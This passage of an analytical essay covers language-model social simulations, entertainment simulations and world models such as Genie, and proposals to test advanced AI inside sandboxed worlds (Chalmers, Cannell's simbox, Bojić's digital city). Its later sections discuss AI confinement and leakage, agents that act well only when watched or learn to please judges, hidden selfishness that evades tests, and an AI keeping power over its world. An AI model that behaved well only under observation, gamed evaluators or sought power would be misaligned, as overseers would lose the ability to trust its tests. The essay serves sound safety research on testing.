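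| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 per cent |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5 per cent |

The last row matters because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The best of these simulations closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. Demographic facts alone, which many simulations rely on, give almost no improvement over guessing the most common answer. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, but researchers can do that only for questions they have already asked.

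The model did worse on the economic games. Its average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey added, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest. Its players were too rational, choosing the option that earned the most more readily than people did. This weakness matters for simulating a nuclear crisis, which is more like a game with stakes than a questionnaire. The study also tested agents one at a time, so it provides no evidence about how a thousand of them would influence one another's opinions.

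### How well simulated societies hold up

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language model agents represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking judges whether the agents seemed human or noting that the outcome resembled a known social pattern. Some researchers used a language model as the judge. None of the studies did the sensitivity analysis the reviewers considered necessary, and most relied on a single run, which the reviewers call "akin to drawing conclusions from a single-case study".

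Comparing simulations with real data didn't always help, because researchers often compared the wrong thing. A simulation of a social media platform is usually meant to show how a change to the feed affects users. Several teams checked whether the agents' posts read like real posts, but they needed to know whether agents reacted to one another's posts when real users would. Another team did compare behaviour and found that its agents went along with others more than people do.

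One of the 35, WarAgent, comes close to Saad's proposal. Language models play countries in conflict, and its developers compared the resulting alliances and declarations of war with historical ones. A match would be hard to interpret because, as Larooij and Törnberg warn, a language model may reproduce historical events from its training data instead of generating them from the agents' interactions. WarAgent's developers tried changing the facts and the anonymity of the countries. Even so, simulations by a model trained on thousands of books about 1914 are doubtful evidence of how often a world like that of 1914 goes to war.

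*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised in September 2026), a much larger review, addresses the same worry. It covers 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Its name comes from six requirements for simulations used to make claims about human groups.

| Requirement | What it means | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4 per cent |
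| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures that the researcher supplies | 92.6 per cent |
| Memory | Agents carry what has happened into later rounds | 83.5 per cent |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 per cent |
| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six models can identify the experiment | 37.7 per cent |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with human data | 36.1 per cent |

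The percentages leave out simulations whose authors reported too little to judge. Only 14 of the 576 clearly met all six.

To test whether models are unaware of an experiment's purpose, the reviewers gave six recent models each simulation's instructions and asked what the experiment was about and how it should turn out. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. They did best on classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which are common in the textbooks they learned from. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models were right in 50.8 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it suggests that more capable models may make worse experimental subjects.

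A model that can identify an experiment when asked won't necessarily recall it while playing a role. But in at least one simulation, the agents' written reasoning cited the theory that the experimenters were testing.

The finding on control is less certain. Language models rated 50.6 per cent of the instructions as steering agents too much, but their ratings differed widely from one another and agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers on a small sample. The models tended to flag even ordinary personality descriptions, which the human reviewers thought a realistic population needs.

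The reviewers then reran five experiments with the flaws removed. One simulated the spread of fake news, and its agents had originally been told to exhibit confirmation bias, as humans often do. Without that instruction, the share who believed the false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Another tested balance theory, which predicts, among other things, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. Its agents had originally received a full list of who liked whom. When they had to work this out from conversation, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 61 to 34 per cent, and agents often stayed friends with two people who hated each other.

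In the third study, 15 agents passed a message along a chain and were told to repeat it as accurately as possible. When the reviewers removed that instruction, the message decayed so quickly that they found no significant difference from a chain told to be as inaccurate as possible. The fourth study had reported that agents follow the majority when told how many others chose each answer. They did so less when they had to learn the others' views from a discussion. Only the fifth study's pattern held. In its simulation of a growing social network, a few agents ended up with very many friends under both designs.

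Under stricter conditions, the group effects in the review's results mostly shrank, and the message chain came nearest to reversing. This is weaker than the review's claim that such effects "often vanish or reverse". The reviewers also chose experiments that had published their code and broke at least one of two key requirements, so the four failures out of five can't be generalised to the whole field. Still, the reruns show that an instruction or a recognisable set-up can produce much of what looks like spontaneous social behaviour.

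They don't establish that the stricter versions resemble people. Without the line about confirmation bias, agents became keen to verify claims independently. Nearly every simulated population reached complete disbelief in false claims about science, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds. Real populations rarely do. The reviewers suggest using models trained only on texts that predate the experiments. That might work for studies of conformity, but a model trained only on texts from before 1950 would be a poor stand-in for people facing twenty-first-century risks.

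Giving models more knowledge doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines models that can correctly state a social science finding but fail to reproduce it when they act as the participants. Giving the models historical material about the original studies did not improve their replication score. Giving them their own correct account of the finding raised the score by 0.067, a difference that chance could explain. *Bias Cascade* argues that knowing how people behave in general doesn't lead a model to act that way, and that the error grows as agents respond to one another. If so, agents that are accurate individually, like those built from interviews, could still produce an inaccurate simulated society.

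Small design choices can affect a simulation's results as much as the agents do, and this was true before language models. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich describe a 1993 study in which Huberman and Glance simulated a population playing the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was still widespread after 200 rounds when all the players updated their strategies at the same moment, but it had disappeared after about 100 when they updated one at a time, as real people would. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) applies the same kind of check to language model agents. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a simulated social network, it changes details such as the format of the character descriptions and repeats each condition 30 times.

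Researchers disagree about what to check simulations against. *SocioVerse2* (2026) has language model agents replay classic agent-based models, including Schelling's, to check that they reproduce known patterns before anyone uses them for forecasts or policy. This can catch a broken simulation, but under *The PIMMUR Principles* it would not count as evidence about people, because the classic models are themselves simplifications and an agent may recognise a famous one and behave as expected.

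### The case for exploratory use

Many people who work with these simulations make more modest claims for them. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that simulations should mainly help researchers explain social patterns and form hypotheses, rather than copy or predict reality. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) recommends them for situations too large, complex or ethically sensitive to study directly. Researchers have used one platform, AgentSociety, to study the spread of inflammatory messages, the effects of a universal basic income and the impact of hurricanes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises treating such results as "hypothesis generators and pre-tests" to be followed by field experiments. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a similar defence from a 2025 machine learning conference, that a government could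 try a policy on simulated groups before deciding whether a trial with real people is worth the money. The article also describes simulated towns that a company built to compare AI models, which doesn't require the agents to resemble people.

This defence works well for hypotheses. If researchers draw a false hypothesis about how rumours spread from a simulation, a later study of real people will probably show that it is wrong, and only one study will have been wasted. Larooij and Törnberg still have a doubt, because a thought experiment teaches something only if people can follow it. Anyone can see why Schelling's agents end up segregated, but explaining the same result in a simulation of a thousand language models may require a separate research project.

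Pre-tests need more from the simulation, because researchers use them to decide what to do next. In their interview study, Park and colleagues confirmed that simulated participants exaggerate the effects of experiments, and that adding interviews and surveys removed a little under half of the exaggeration. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so if a simulated pilot doubled the apparent effect, researchers would recruit only a quarter of the people they need. They might then miss a real effect and drop a policy that works.

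If a simulation of nuclear war or another catastrophe is wrong, there is no later study to catch the mistake. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich discuss what policymakers can do when simulations yield a set of possible futures without probabilities. Policymakers can choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, or one that does acceptably well in enough of the futures. Either choice can depend on which futures the researchers included. If someone adds a run in which disarmament talks provoke a war, policymakers following the first rule may reject disarmament, however far-fetched the run, because the method gives them no way to discount it.

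## Simulated worlds as entertainment

Simulated worlds made for entertainment need less accuracy than those made for the other two uses, because governments won't rely on them for decisions such as how to plan their defences. Some writers expect most simulated worlds to be made for entertainment.

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), a response to an early draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson expects our descendants to run some simulations of history out of academic interest, but "perhaps the vast majority" for storytelling and entertainment. He guesses at their motives by analogy with ours, as Turchin and colleagues later did when they counted films, games and books.

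Whether most simulations today are entertainment depends on what counts as a simulation. A film or novel gives only a fixed account of a universe and doesn't simulate one, because nobody can take actions inside it. If films and novels are excluded, the argument rests on computer games, which probably still outnumber research simulations, given how many people start a game every day. The argument also assumes that tastes will stay much the same, and Hanson concedes that future simulators' reasons will differ from ours in ways we don't anticipate.

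Even if most simulated worlds are games, most simulated people may live in other kinds of simulation. An eight-hour simulated party with a hundred guests contains 800 hours of simulated life. A research simulation of eight billion people over a century contains about 7 × 10¹⁵ hours, the equivalent of nearly nine trillion such parties.

### What entertainers would simulate

Hanson gives the example of someone in the future who wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation runs for a single night and contains the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the visitor leaves to wander the city, the program might replace the guests with pedestrians. It could use statistics or stored records of earlier simulated people to represent people far from the action. Some faces in a crowd might be very simple programs that wiggle and mumble, like extras in a film.

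Hanson also expects people who simulate worlds for entertainment to prefer famous people, turning points in history and anything dramatic, whether funny, violent or heroic. They may stop a simulation when they get bored, and some may play a moral God who rewards and punishes the inhabitants. He therefore advises people who might be in a simulation to live more for today, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep the famous people around them happy.

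The advice is only as reliable as its guesses about the simulators' motives. In *Re* (2001), a mailing-list post, Hanson quotes an objection from Hal Finney, who counted 21 "ifs" in the essay and thought such speculation depended too much on what the simulators want. In *Fwd* (2001), a post from the same week, Lee Corbin takes the opposite view of their motives. He expects people to simulate the past mainly to answer historical questions, and he suspects that a simulation with fewer than a billion people could be unrealistic. Hanson replies that someone curious about one battle might not need to simulate the whole world.

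One objection is that most lives are too dull to make a good game. If so, someone who lives like the Count of Monte Cristo has more reason than a medieval peasant to suspect an entertainment simulation. Turchin and colleagues, who raise the objection, also suggest that the real player may appear only rarely and leave the character to run semi-autonomously the rest of the time, which would answer it.

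The objection applies to whether our own world is a game, not to the forecast that most simulated worlds will be games, since those worlds could be full of adventurers. Dull activities can also entertain, as many people now pay to play games about farming and driving lorries. But the objection is stronger when combined with Hanson's point about extras. An entertainer who needed a crowd of dull people could fake one with little computation, and would have little reason to simulate a full inner life for each person.

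### A universe for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of Turchin's co-authors, has proposed simulated worlds as a way to make powerful AI safe. An AI that served all of humanity would have to merge billions of people's preferences, and any merger would disappoint somebody because people want incompatible things. If one neighbour wants a silent village and the other wants a racetrack, a shared world can satisfy only one of them. Yampolskiy would instead give each person a simulated universe that the AI runs to that person's taste. The AI would still have to learn what each person wants, but it would no longer have to settle disputes between them. Turchin and colleagues expect these personal universes to be full of simulations of human history, which would increase the share of simulations made for entertainment.

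This works well for the racetrack, because each neighbour cares mainly about their own surroundings. But many preferences are about other people, and separate worlds don't resolve the conflicts these cause. A father may want to live with his actual daughter, who wants to live somewhere else, and a simulated daughter wouldn't give him what he wants. A missionary may want everyone to share her faith. Someone who hates cruelty will object to it in other people's universes as well as in their own.

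A personal universe also needs inhabitants. Unless they are conscious, the owner is alone. But conscious inhabitants have their own preferences, so the conflict starts again inside the universe, and the owner may have duties to them. Lem's deposed tyrant had a universe of this kind, and Trurl's colleague was appalled on behalf of its subjects.

Another objection is that every personal universe would run on computers in the host world, where people could still quarrel over how to divide the computing power. The AI that ran the universes would have complete control over everyone in them, so it would have to be trustworthy before anyone moved in. Some people would also refuse to move. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience, and thought that many people would decline to use it because they want to do things and not just have the experience of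 doing them. Unlike the user of Nozick's machine, the owner of a personal universe would make real choices, but someone who wants to cure a disease in the host world couldn't do it from inside one.

### How a generated world works

Hanson's model for the party was the holodeck, a room in *Star Trek* that produces any setting a visitor asks for. The nearest existing thing is an interactive world model, a neural network that generates the next moment of an environment from what has happened so far and what the user does. A conventional game keeps a record of its world, in which a certain house stands at certain coordinates with its door open, and draws pictures from that record. A world model of this kind keeps no such record and works from the pictures themselves:

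1. The user describes a scene or supplies an image, and the model generates an opening frame.
2. The user presses a key to move or turn, or types an event such as "it starts to rain".
3. The model takes the description, the earlier frames and the new input, and predicts the next frame.
4. It displays that frame and adds it to the history from which it will predict the following one.
5. It repeats the last three steps many times a second.

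In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that generating a world frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once, because each mistake becomes part of the history for the next frame and inaccuracies accumulate. When a user returns to a place after a minute, the model must also refer back to what the place looked like, and it has to do this several times a second as new inputs arrive.

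Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, imagines a castle that gains a tower while the visitor is round the corner. A filmmaker exploring a shot might manage with that, but the designer of a lasting game world would have a problem. Some invented numbers show how quickly such problems can build up. Suppose that the model has a 99.9 per cent chance of carrying the number of towers correctly from one frame to the next. At 24 frames a second, a minute contains 1,440 frames, and the chance that the castle is still right at the end is

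0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 24 per cent

If the castle has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving each frame, it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving the minute, but only about a 0.02 per cent chance of surviving an hour, which contains 86,400 frames. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors aren't. A model that can look back at earlier frames may correct a mistake, but once a wrong tower has been in view for a while, the earlier frames also support keeping it.

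Early systems lost information about the game world almost immediately. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, Google's GameNGen, which generates the shooting game *Doom*, loses track of the player's ammunition and of enemies that have left the screen within seconds. *Genie 2* (Willison, 2024) describes Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that produced a new world whenever the player looked straight up. Google DeepMind's Genie models have improved on this, although the published figures for the latest two are hard to compare.

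| Model | Announced | Resolution | How long its worlds last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Up to 60 seconds in theory, often less in practice |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | Several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p | One or two minutes, depending on the source |

The figures for Genie 2 come from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

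### What Genie 4 adds

Genie 4, the newest Genie model, isn't clearly an advance over Genie 3 in how long a world lasts. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced it on 27 October in *Genie 4*. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That limit is the 60-second cap that MediaPost reported for the public version of Genie 3 in Google's web app, Project Genie. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had described Genie 3 as largely consistent for several minutes. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives the new model only "around a minute of continuous interaction", and AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that Google has extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes.

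Genie 4 adds sound, including footsteps, crowds and characters who can talk to the user. In an interview, DeepMind's Hang Qi said that one model predicts sound and picture together, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news article *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). Users can type to change the weather, move the camera or add characters while the world runs, although Genie 3 already allowed some similar changes.

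In this system, Google's Gemini Omni provides knowledge of how real things look and behave, and Gemini 3.8 Flash plans the scene. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the steps if the user does something unexpected. 虎嗅网 uses a kitchen fire to show why planning is needed. A model that only continues the picture may produce random changes, whereas a planner can make sure that smoke appears, then the sprinklers start, and then the people react.

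Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift, more noticeably as a session goes on, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a lot. Depictions of real places aren't perfectly accurate, text is often legible only if the user included it in the description, and the sound needs more work. Accurate interaction between users and several independent characters is still a research problem. Four of the six limitations (interaction, real places, text and session length) were also listed for Genie 3 fourteen months earlier.

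Google released Genie 4 to the public despite these limitations. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November, and *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) announced access for software developers a day later. A minute in a simulated world can be fun even if the world drifts, and DeepMind also suggests using these worlds for filmmaking, teaching and training AI agents.

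### Whether one world could serve all three uses

A company with a detailed simulated world might want to sell tickets to it, let historians study it and test AI systems in it at the same time. But the customers would change what the historians and AI testers were trying to measure.

Audience boredom alone could bias estimates drawn from these simulations. In the earlier example, a century has a 9.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the simulation gets this risk exactly right, about 95 of 1,000 simulated centuries contain a war. Suppose audiences watch all of those to the end but lose interest in half of the 905 peaceful ones, which the company then switches off. A historian who counts only completed centuries finds 95 wars in about 548, or 17 per cent. If the company kept records of the runs it stopped, the historian could correct for the missing ones, at least roughly.

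Interference by players is harder to allow for. A player who talks a simulated president out of a launch has removed the event the historian wanted to observe. The historian could discard every run in which a player intervened, but players are drawn to eventful runs, so the remaining runs would be mostly those in which little happened. A study of how people behave in games would not have this problem, because the players would be its subjects.

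Simulations built for entertainment also put detail in the wrong places for research, since a game can make up whatever its players don't see. Generated worlds take this to an extreme because the model produces only what the user sees and hears. If a planner directs events, as Gemini does in Genie 4's kitchen fire, a safety engineer who studied the result would learn the planner's prediction of what sprinklers do, which may not match what real sprinklers do.

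A test of an AI system needs controlled conditions too. To find out whether an agent helps others only when someone is watching, a tester has to run the same scene with and without the onlooker and change nothing else. A controlled test can still be dramatic. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* recommends testing an agent in a fantasy adventure where it gains great powers and then saves or destroys its world, which would also make a decent game.

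Cannell thinks his test worlds could have entertainment value and overlap somewhat with games. He sees little risk in streaming one to an audience like a television programme. Taking part is riskier because human players have their own motives. A player might torment an agent to see what happens, or mention computers to one that isn't supposed to know about them. Still, Cannell thinks some careful participation may help to get the first populations of agents started. Watching is safe as long as nothing passes back into the world, but if the company kept popular agents running and dropped the rest, the audience would in effect be selecting for entertaining agents.

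Research, entertainment and AI testing can share a simulation engine more easily than a simulated world. Revenue from games may fund the engine, as it once helped fund AI's hardware. People bought graphics chips to play games, and Cannell dates the take-off of modern neural networks to when researchers got them running on those chips. He expects the neural simulators behind photorealistic games to spread to every other kind of simulation. MediaPost predicts that subscriptions like the one for Project Genie will earn Google major revenue.

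Players pay for what they notice, such as better pictures, quicker responses and characters who talk. They have less reason to pay for a correct account of why wars start, or for a world that runs undisturbed for a century. Games would therefore improve the look of research simulations more than their accuracy. They would help AI testing more, since a test world can be fictional. However, Cannell estimates that simulating the environment costs little compared with running the advanced AI inside it, in which case revenue from games would cover the smaller part of the bill.

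## The proposal to test advanced AI inside a simulated world

Developers can't give an AI real power just to see whether it would abuse that power. In a simulated world, as in Saad's virtual boxing, they could harmlessly give it power and watch how it treated the other inhabitants.

### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers proposed a version of this in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference about machines that surpass human intelligence. According to Wood's summary of the talk, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), developers should build AI only in simulated worlds, give it no way out (no "red pills", a reference to *The Matrix*), let nothing in from outside, and go slowly.

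Chalmers (2010) gave the full argument in *The Singularity*. The title refers to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones still. It could end in superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but didn't care whether people existed, he would not expect people to survive in the long run. He therefore argues that developers should try to build in good values and check that they have succeeded before the system can act on our world.

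The check would go roughly like this:

1. Developers create the AI in a virtual world whose laws allow no action that leads outside.
2. They don't talk to it, and they keep information about human beings out of its world.
3. They watch its behaviour, and the processing behind it, in many different environments.
4. If it looks dangerous, they leave it in isolation.
5. If it looks benign and useful, they open the barriers in stages, with limited conversation first, and later a means of acting in our world and access to its own code.

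Chalmers considers switching off a world of conscious AIs a form of genocide, so he would slow the simulation down instead. This could give its developers much more time. If a simulation runs a thousand times faster than the host world, its inhabitants have nearly three years to think for every day the developers spend discussing them. At a thousandth of the host world's speed, the simulation advances less than a minute and a half per day.

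Chalmers also considers running the AIs' minds as separate programs, outside the simulated physics, which takes less computing. Inhabitants who opened a skull would not find the brain that controlled the body, so they would probably conclude that minds are not physical. They would also have trouble improving their own minds, since nothing in their world would give them access to the code. An intelligence explosion could still start if they built computers and designed AI on those, but Chalmers expects it to be constrained by the host computer's limited power.

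Yampolskiy, who has also analysed how to confine an AI, thinks developers should never release one, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries that has the same main title as the original article. He argues that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI of greater than human intelligence sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. He concedes in the original article that competition between developers could undermine his own proposal, because they may skip any precaution that slows them down.

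### The simbox

Cannell's simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", tests AI designs more than individual minds. A design here means an AI's structure and learning rules, before it has learned anything. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes growing agents from each design in simulated worlds, scoring them on intelligence and altruism, and improving the design until the scores are good enough. Developers would then train a new mind of the same design in the real world, so the mind they release would usually never have lived in a simbox.

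Cannell's proposed designs imitate the way he thinks human altruism develops. A young agent first seeks what he calls empowerment, the ability to affect its own future, because this drives it to explore and learn. As it learns to predict what other agents want, the design should gradually shift control from this drive to concern for them. An agent may learn too little about the world or about others if the shift comes too early, and may already be powerful and selfish if it comes too late. Cannell therefore expects scores to fluctuate as agents grow up, and would not reject a design for producing selfish young agents.

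The first simbox could be a text adventure. Agents would type commands, including messages to one another, and a language model would describe what happened. Later versions might resemble *Minecraft* and eventually *The Matrix*, though usually in a fantasy setting. The inhabitants would be born and die there, with no internet and little technology. Without words such as "computation" and "simulation", they would have trouble even suspecting that they live in a simulation. They would also be less dangerous. Cannell suggests imagining Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. Either might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer.

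But developers also want to know whether a design could produce good inventors, who would have little to do in a world without technology. Cannell proposes adding a system of magic, which can be a hard intellectual puzzle that agents have practical reasons to solve. Spells can also stand in for particular technologies, such as a doomsday spell for nuclear weapons or resurrection for the copying of minds into computers. Designers could write the rules so that discoveries that took humanity centuries take the inhabitants a few years.

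An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness is weak evidence about its motives. An agent that merely suspects it is in a simulation might behave well for similar reasons. Cannell worries about religion more than about escapes, because human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement. He would write belief systems without it, and finds Confucianism and some Greek philosophy encouraging examples. If that failed, he would have the gods judge people on something unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs came close to this, with a paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

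Random panels of human judges score the agents in situations where their interests conflict with other agents' interests. The judges can look at an agent's past thoughts as well as its actions. Developers can score many more cases by training simpler AI systems to predict the judges' ratings. The agents never learn their scores, because an agent rewarded for high scores could learn to please the judges instead of helping its neighbours.

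The developers, however, see the scores and use them to choose designs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate designs would produce reliably altruistic minds, and that one run of the test passes all 10, along with 5 per cent of the other 990. About 60 designs pass, but only 10 of them would produce reliably altruistic minds. If a second run makes independent errors, only two or three bad designs pass both. Cannell calls for many evaluations, but repeating them helps only with errors that vary from run to run. A design whose agents turn selfish only when they can copy themselves would pass every time in simulated worlds where copying is impossible.

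### The final choice

Cannell wants the most promising designs to face a last test in which an agent gains power over its whole world. Suppose an agent called Ansa grows up in a fishing village, masters magic, and survives a long war as the only person able to cast one last spell. Most of the people she knew are dead. She can bring everyone back and give them lasting power, but the spell will kill her. Or she can rule the world permanently at everyone else's expense, and the dead will stay dead. Cannell chose these options because a future AI might face a similar choice between empowering humanity, even if that requires a great sacrifice from the AI, and keeping power.

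If Ansa saves the others, the judges have good evidence of altruism, provided her thoughts show that she understood the choice, wanted to live and expected no reward. Winning the war doesn't count against her. An altruistic agent might seize power to keep it from a tyrant, so what matters is how she uses it.

A decision to keep power is harder to interpret. Many decent people would refuse to die for strangers but might gladly share power if the spell allowed it. Cannell sets the standard at the most altruistic humans, so his test will reject some designs that would have been safe. That is acceptable if developers have plenty of designs to choose from. They can also add milder choices, in which the winner must give up some comfort or status to help others, to find out how much a design will sacrifice.

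An agent willing to sacrifice itself can still misjudge what others want. Cannell therefore suggests that developers run several worlds in parallel. At the end, they would copy out all the agents except the winners, living and dead, show them what each winner has done, and let them choose which world to live in. He compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from economics that measures how much one participant's presence or decision benefits or harms everyone else.

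Counting the losers' choices would not quite measure this. For example, suppose four agents rate their lives out of ten before and after the winner's decision.

| Agent | Before | In world A | In world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total change | | +6 | +8 |

Three of the four agents would choose world A, although the winner of world B did more good in total and harmed nobody. The developers would notice the fourth agent's misery only if they asked how strongly each agent preferred one world to the other. The agents would also need a reason to answer honestly, which the economic mechanism provides by charging participants for their effect on others.

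### A digital city

Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *CERN for AI*, propose a virtual-reality city that resembles the real world as closely as possible. It is built with a game engine such as Unity or Unreal, and a language model runs each of its "digital citizens". The citizens differ in the five personality traits that psychologists commonly use, including extraversion and conscientiousness. They go where they like, choose their own activities and seek out others who share their interests. Researchers watch for harmful behaviour and correct it, partly by rewarding the citizens for good actions. They could also use the city to try out AI in healthcare, education or government before anyone relies on it there.

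AIs that researchers already trust would teach and control the AIs under test. This could save a lot of human work, but the researchers need another way to find out which AIs to trust, and any mistake they make in choosing them would affect the city. Using one city for both training and testing is also risky. If the researchers reward a citizen for returning lost wallets, they can't then treat a returned wallet as independent evidence of honesty. They would have to keep some situations out of the training and use them only for tests.

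The project is named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because both are large and need many disciplines. The 2024 paper presents a theoretical framework based on ten theories and methods selected from more than 200, but it doesn't design an international institution. In a magazine article also called *CERN for AI*, Bojić (2025) proposes an AI observatory that would regularly question language models about their values and compare the answers with surveys of people. Its findings and those from the simulated worlds would guide regulation, with countries cooperating through the United Nations.

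Bojić argued in an interview that the world needs independent tests because AI companies and regulators now do all the testing, and outsiders can't tell who tested what (Stojkovski, 2026, *This Serbian scientist has a plan to prevent the next AI disaster*). His facility was still a proposal in July 2026.

European politicians use the name "CERN for AI" for a different proposal, a well-funded research institution that would develop trustworthy AI. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for such an institution, and CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for one. According to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Bojić welcomed her proposal but asked that it include robust testing environments.

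### The common argument

These proposals share an argument with five premises:

1. **Richness.** The simulated world brings out the abilities and motives that matter for safety.
2. **Unawareness.** The AI does not know that it is in a test.
3. **Transfer.** Its behaviour inside the simulation predicts its behaviour outside.
4. **Separation.** The simulation stays separate from the host world.
5. **Permissibility.** Running the simulation is morally acceptable.

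If all five hold, developers can safely and permissibly find out whether to give the AI access to the host world. Bojić and colleagues say little about unawareness, but their test also depends on it.

If the premise of richness, unawareness or transfer fails, the test can give a wrong answer, and developers may release a dangerous system with more confidence than if they had never tested it. If separation fails, the test itself can cause the disaster. Experiments on existing AI systems can provide evidence about unawareness and transfer, while richness and separation depend more on what the builders put into the world and keep out of it.

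### How rich the world must be

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist and one of Chalmers's commentators, objected that intelligence is more than information processing and depends on having a body. If so, an AI in a bare simulation might never become intelligent enough to be worth testing.

Chalmers answers that developers can supply whatever is missing. They could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its body along with its physical and cultural surroundings. The second option would take more computing power than simulating a brain alone, but he sees no obstacle in principle.

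This is a convincing reply to someone who thinks simulated intelligence is impossible, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to run a test soon. A robot body would put the AI in our world, which the test is meant to avoid. With a simulated body, the difficulty is time, because Chalmers was defending a forecast about the coming centuries. He allows two centuries for simulating the brain in enough detail and another for the body and its interactions with the environment, though he admits this rough estimate is not science. Developers who don't copy a brain may need far less time, but Chalmers's reply doesn't show how much less.

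Culture is harder to supply than a body. Copying ours would give the AI a lot of information about the people outside, while letting the inhabitants develop their own could take many generations to produce anything as elaborate as a legal system. Cannell proposes that human writers invent the culture with help from language models. This is quicker, but it limits the culture the agents grow up in to what the writers thought to include.

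Heylighen also suggested that an AI without values would stop improving, because values need a rich environment to develop. Chalmers replies that this is no problem for an AI that has such an environment. But if an agent's values come largely from its surroundings, a design tested in a simbox village full of magic may develop different values when developers train it in our world. Cannell's plan depends on the design turning out much the same in both.

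The more closely a simulated world resembles ours, the more developers can learn about how an AI would behave here, but the more the AI can also learn about us. Developers would have to trade realism against safety or cost, as four features of the world show.

| To observe | The world needs | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent cheats its neighbours | One village | Little |
| How it treats foreigners | Several societies with different customs | Many more minds to run |
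| Whether it wants ever more power | Vast resources within reach | The world must stay convincing as the agent uses them |
| What it does when it can copy or rewrite itself | Computers, or magic with the same effect | Computers would give it the idea of a simulation |

Filling the foreign societies with Bostrom's shadow-people, who are only partly simulated, would take less computing power. But if an agent noticed how shallow they were and treated them badly, the judges would not know whether it was cruel to foreigners or had correctly worked out that these particular foreigners had no feelings to hurt.

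Limited resources cause a similar problem. An agent might be content to run a valley with twelve farms because there is nothing else to have, but become ambitious on a planet with oil fields and data centres. Level-of-detail methods can make a simulated world look enormous, but they save less computation if the agent tries to use all of it. If developers stop the agent from doing so, they may reveal that the world is simulated.

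For the last row of the table, a designer could write a magic spell that perfectly copies whoever casts it, then see whether an agent fills the world with copies of itself. This would reveal something about the agent's motives without teaching it about computers. It would not show whether the agent could find a flaw in a bank's software, because the world has no banks or software. Simple worlds are therefore better for revealing motives than for measuring dangerous abilities, which developers would need to test in other ways.

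The digital city has the opposite balance. It could contain banks, software and the temptations of modern life, but Bojić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure it would include everything that might matter in the real world. Its citizens would also have to imitate people well. Bojić told Stojkovski that AI agents in his team's simulated social media could maintain a consistent persona with up to 95 per cent accuracy, while an earlier study had found 76.3 per cent accuracy in replicating human behaviour. The second figure is more relevant here, because a citizen with a consistent persona could still react to a threat or a bribe in a way no human would.

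### Keeping the simulation separate

Separation is an old problem in computing. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the difficulty of confining a program so that it can't leak information. For an AI in a simulated world, Chalmers argues that complete confinement is impossible, or at least pointless:

1. A simulation is useful to its makers only if they can observe it.
2. When they observe it, information leaves the simulation and affects what they do.
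3. The makers can also let the AI out, for example by connecting it to the internet.
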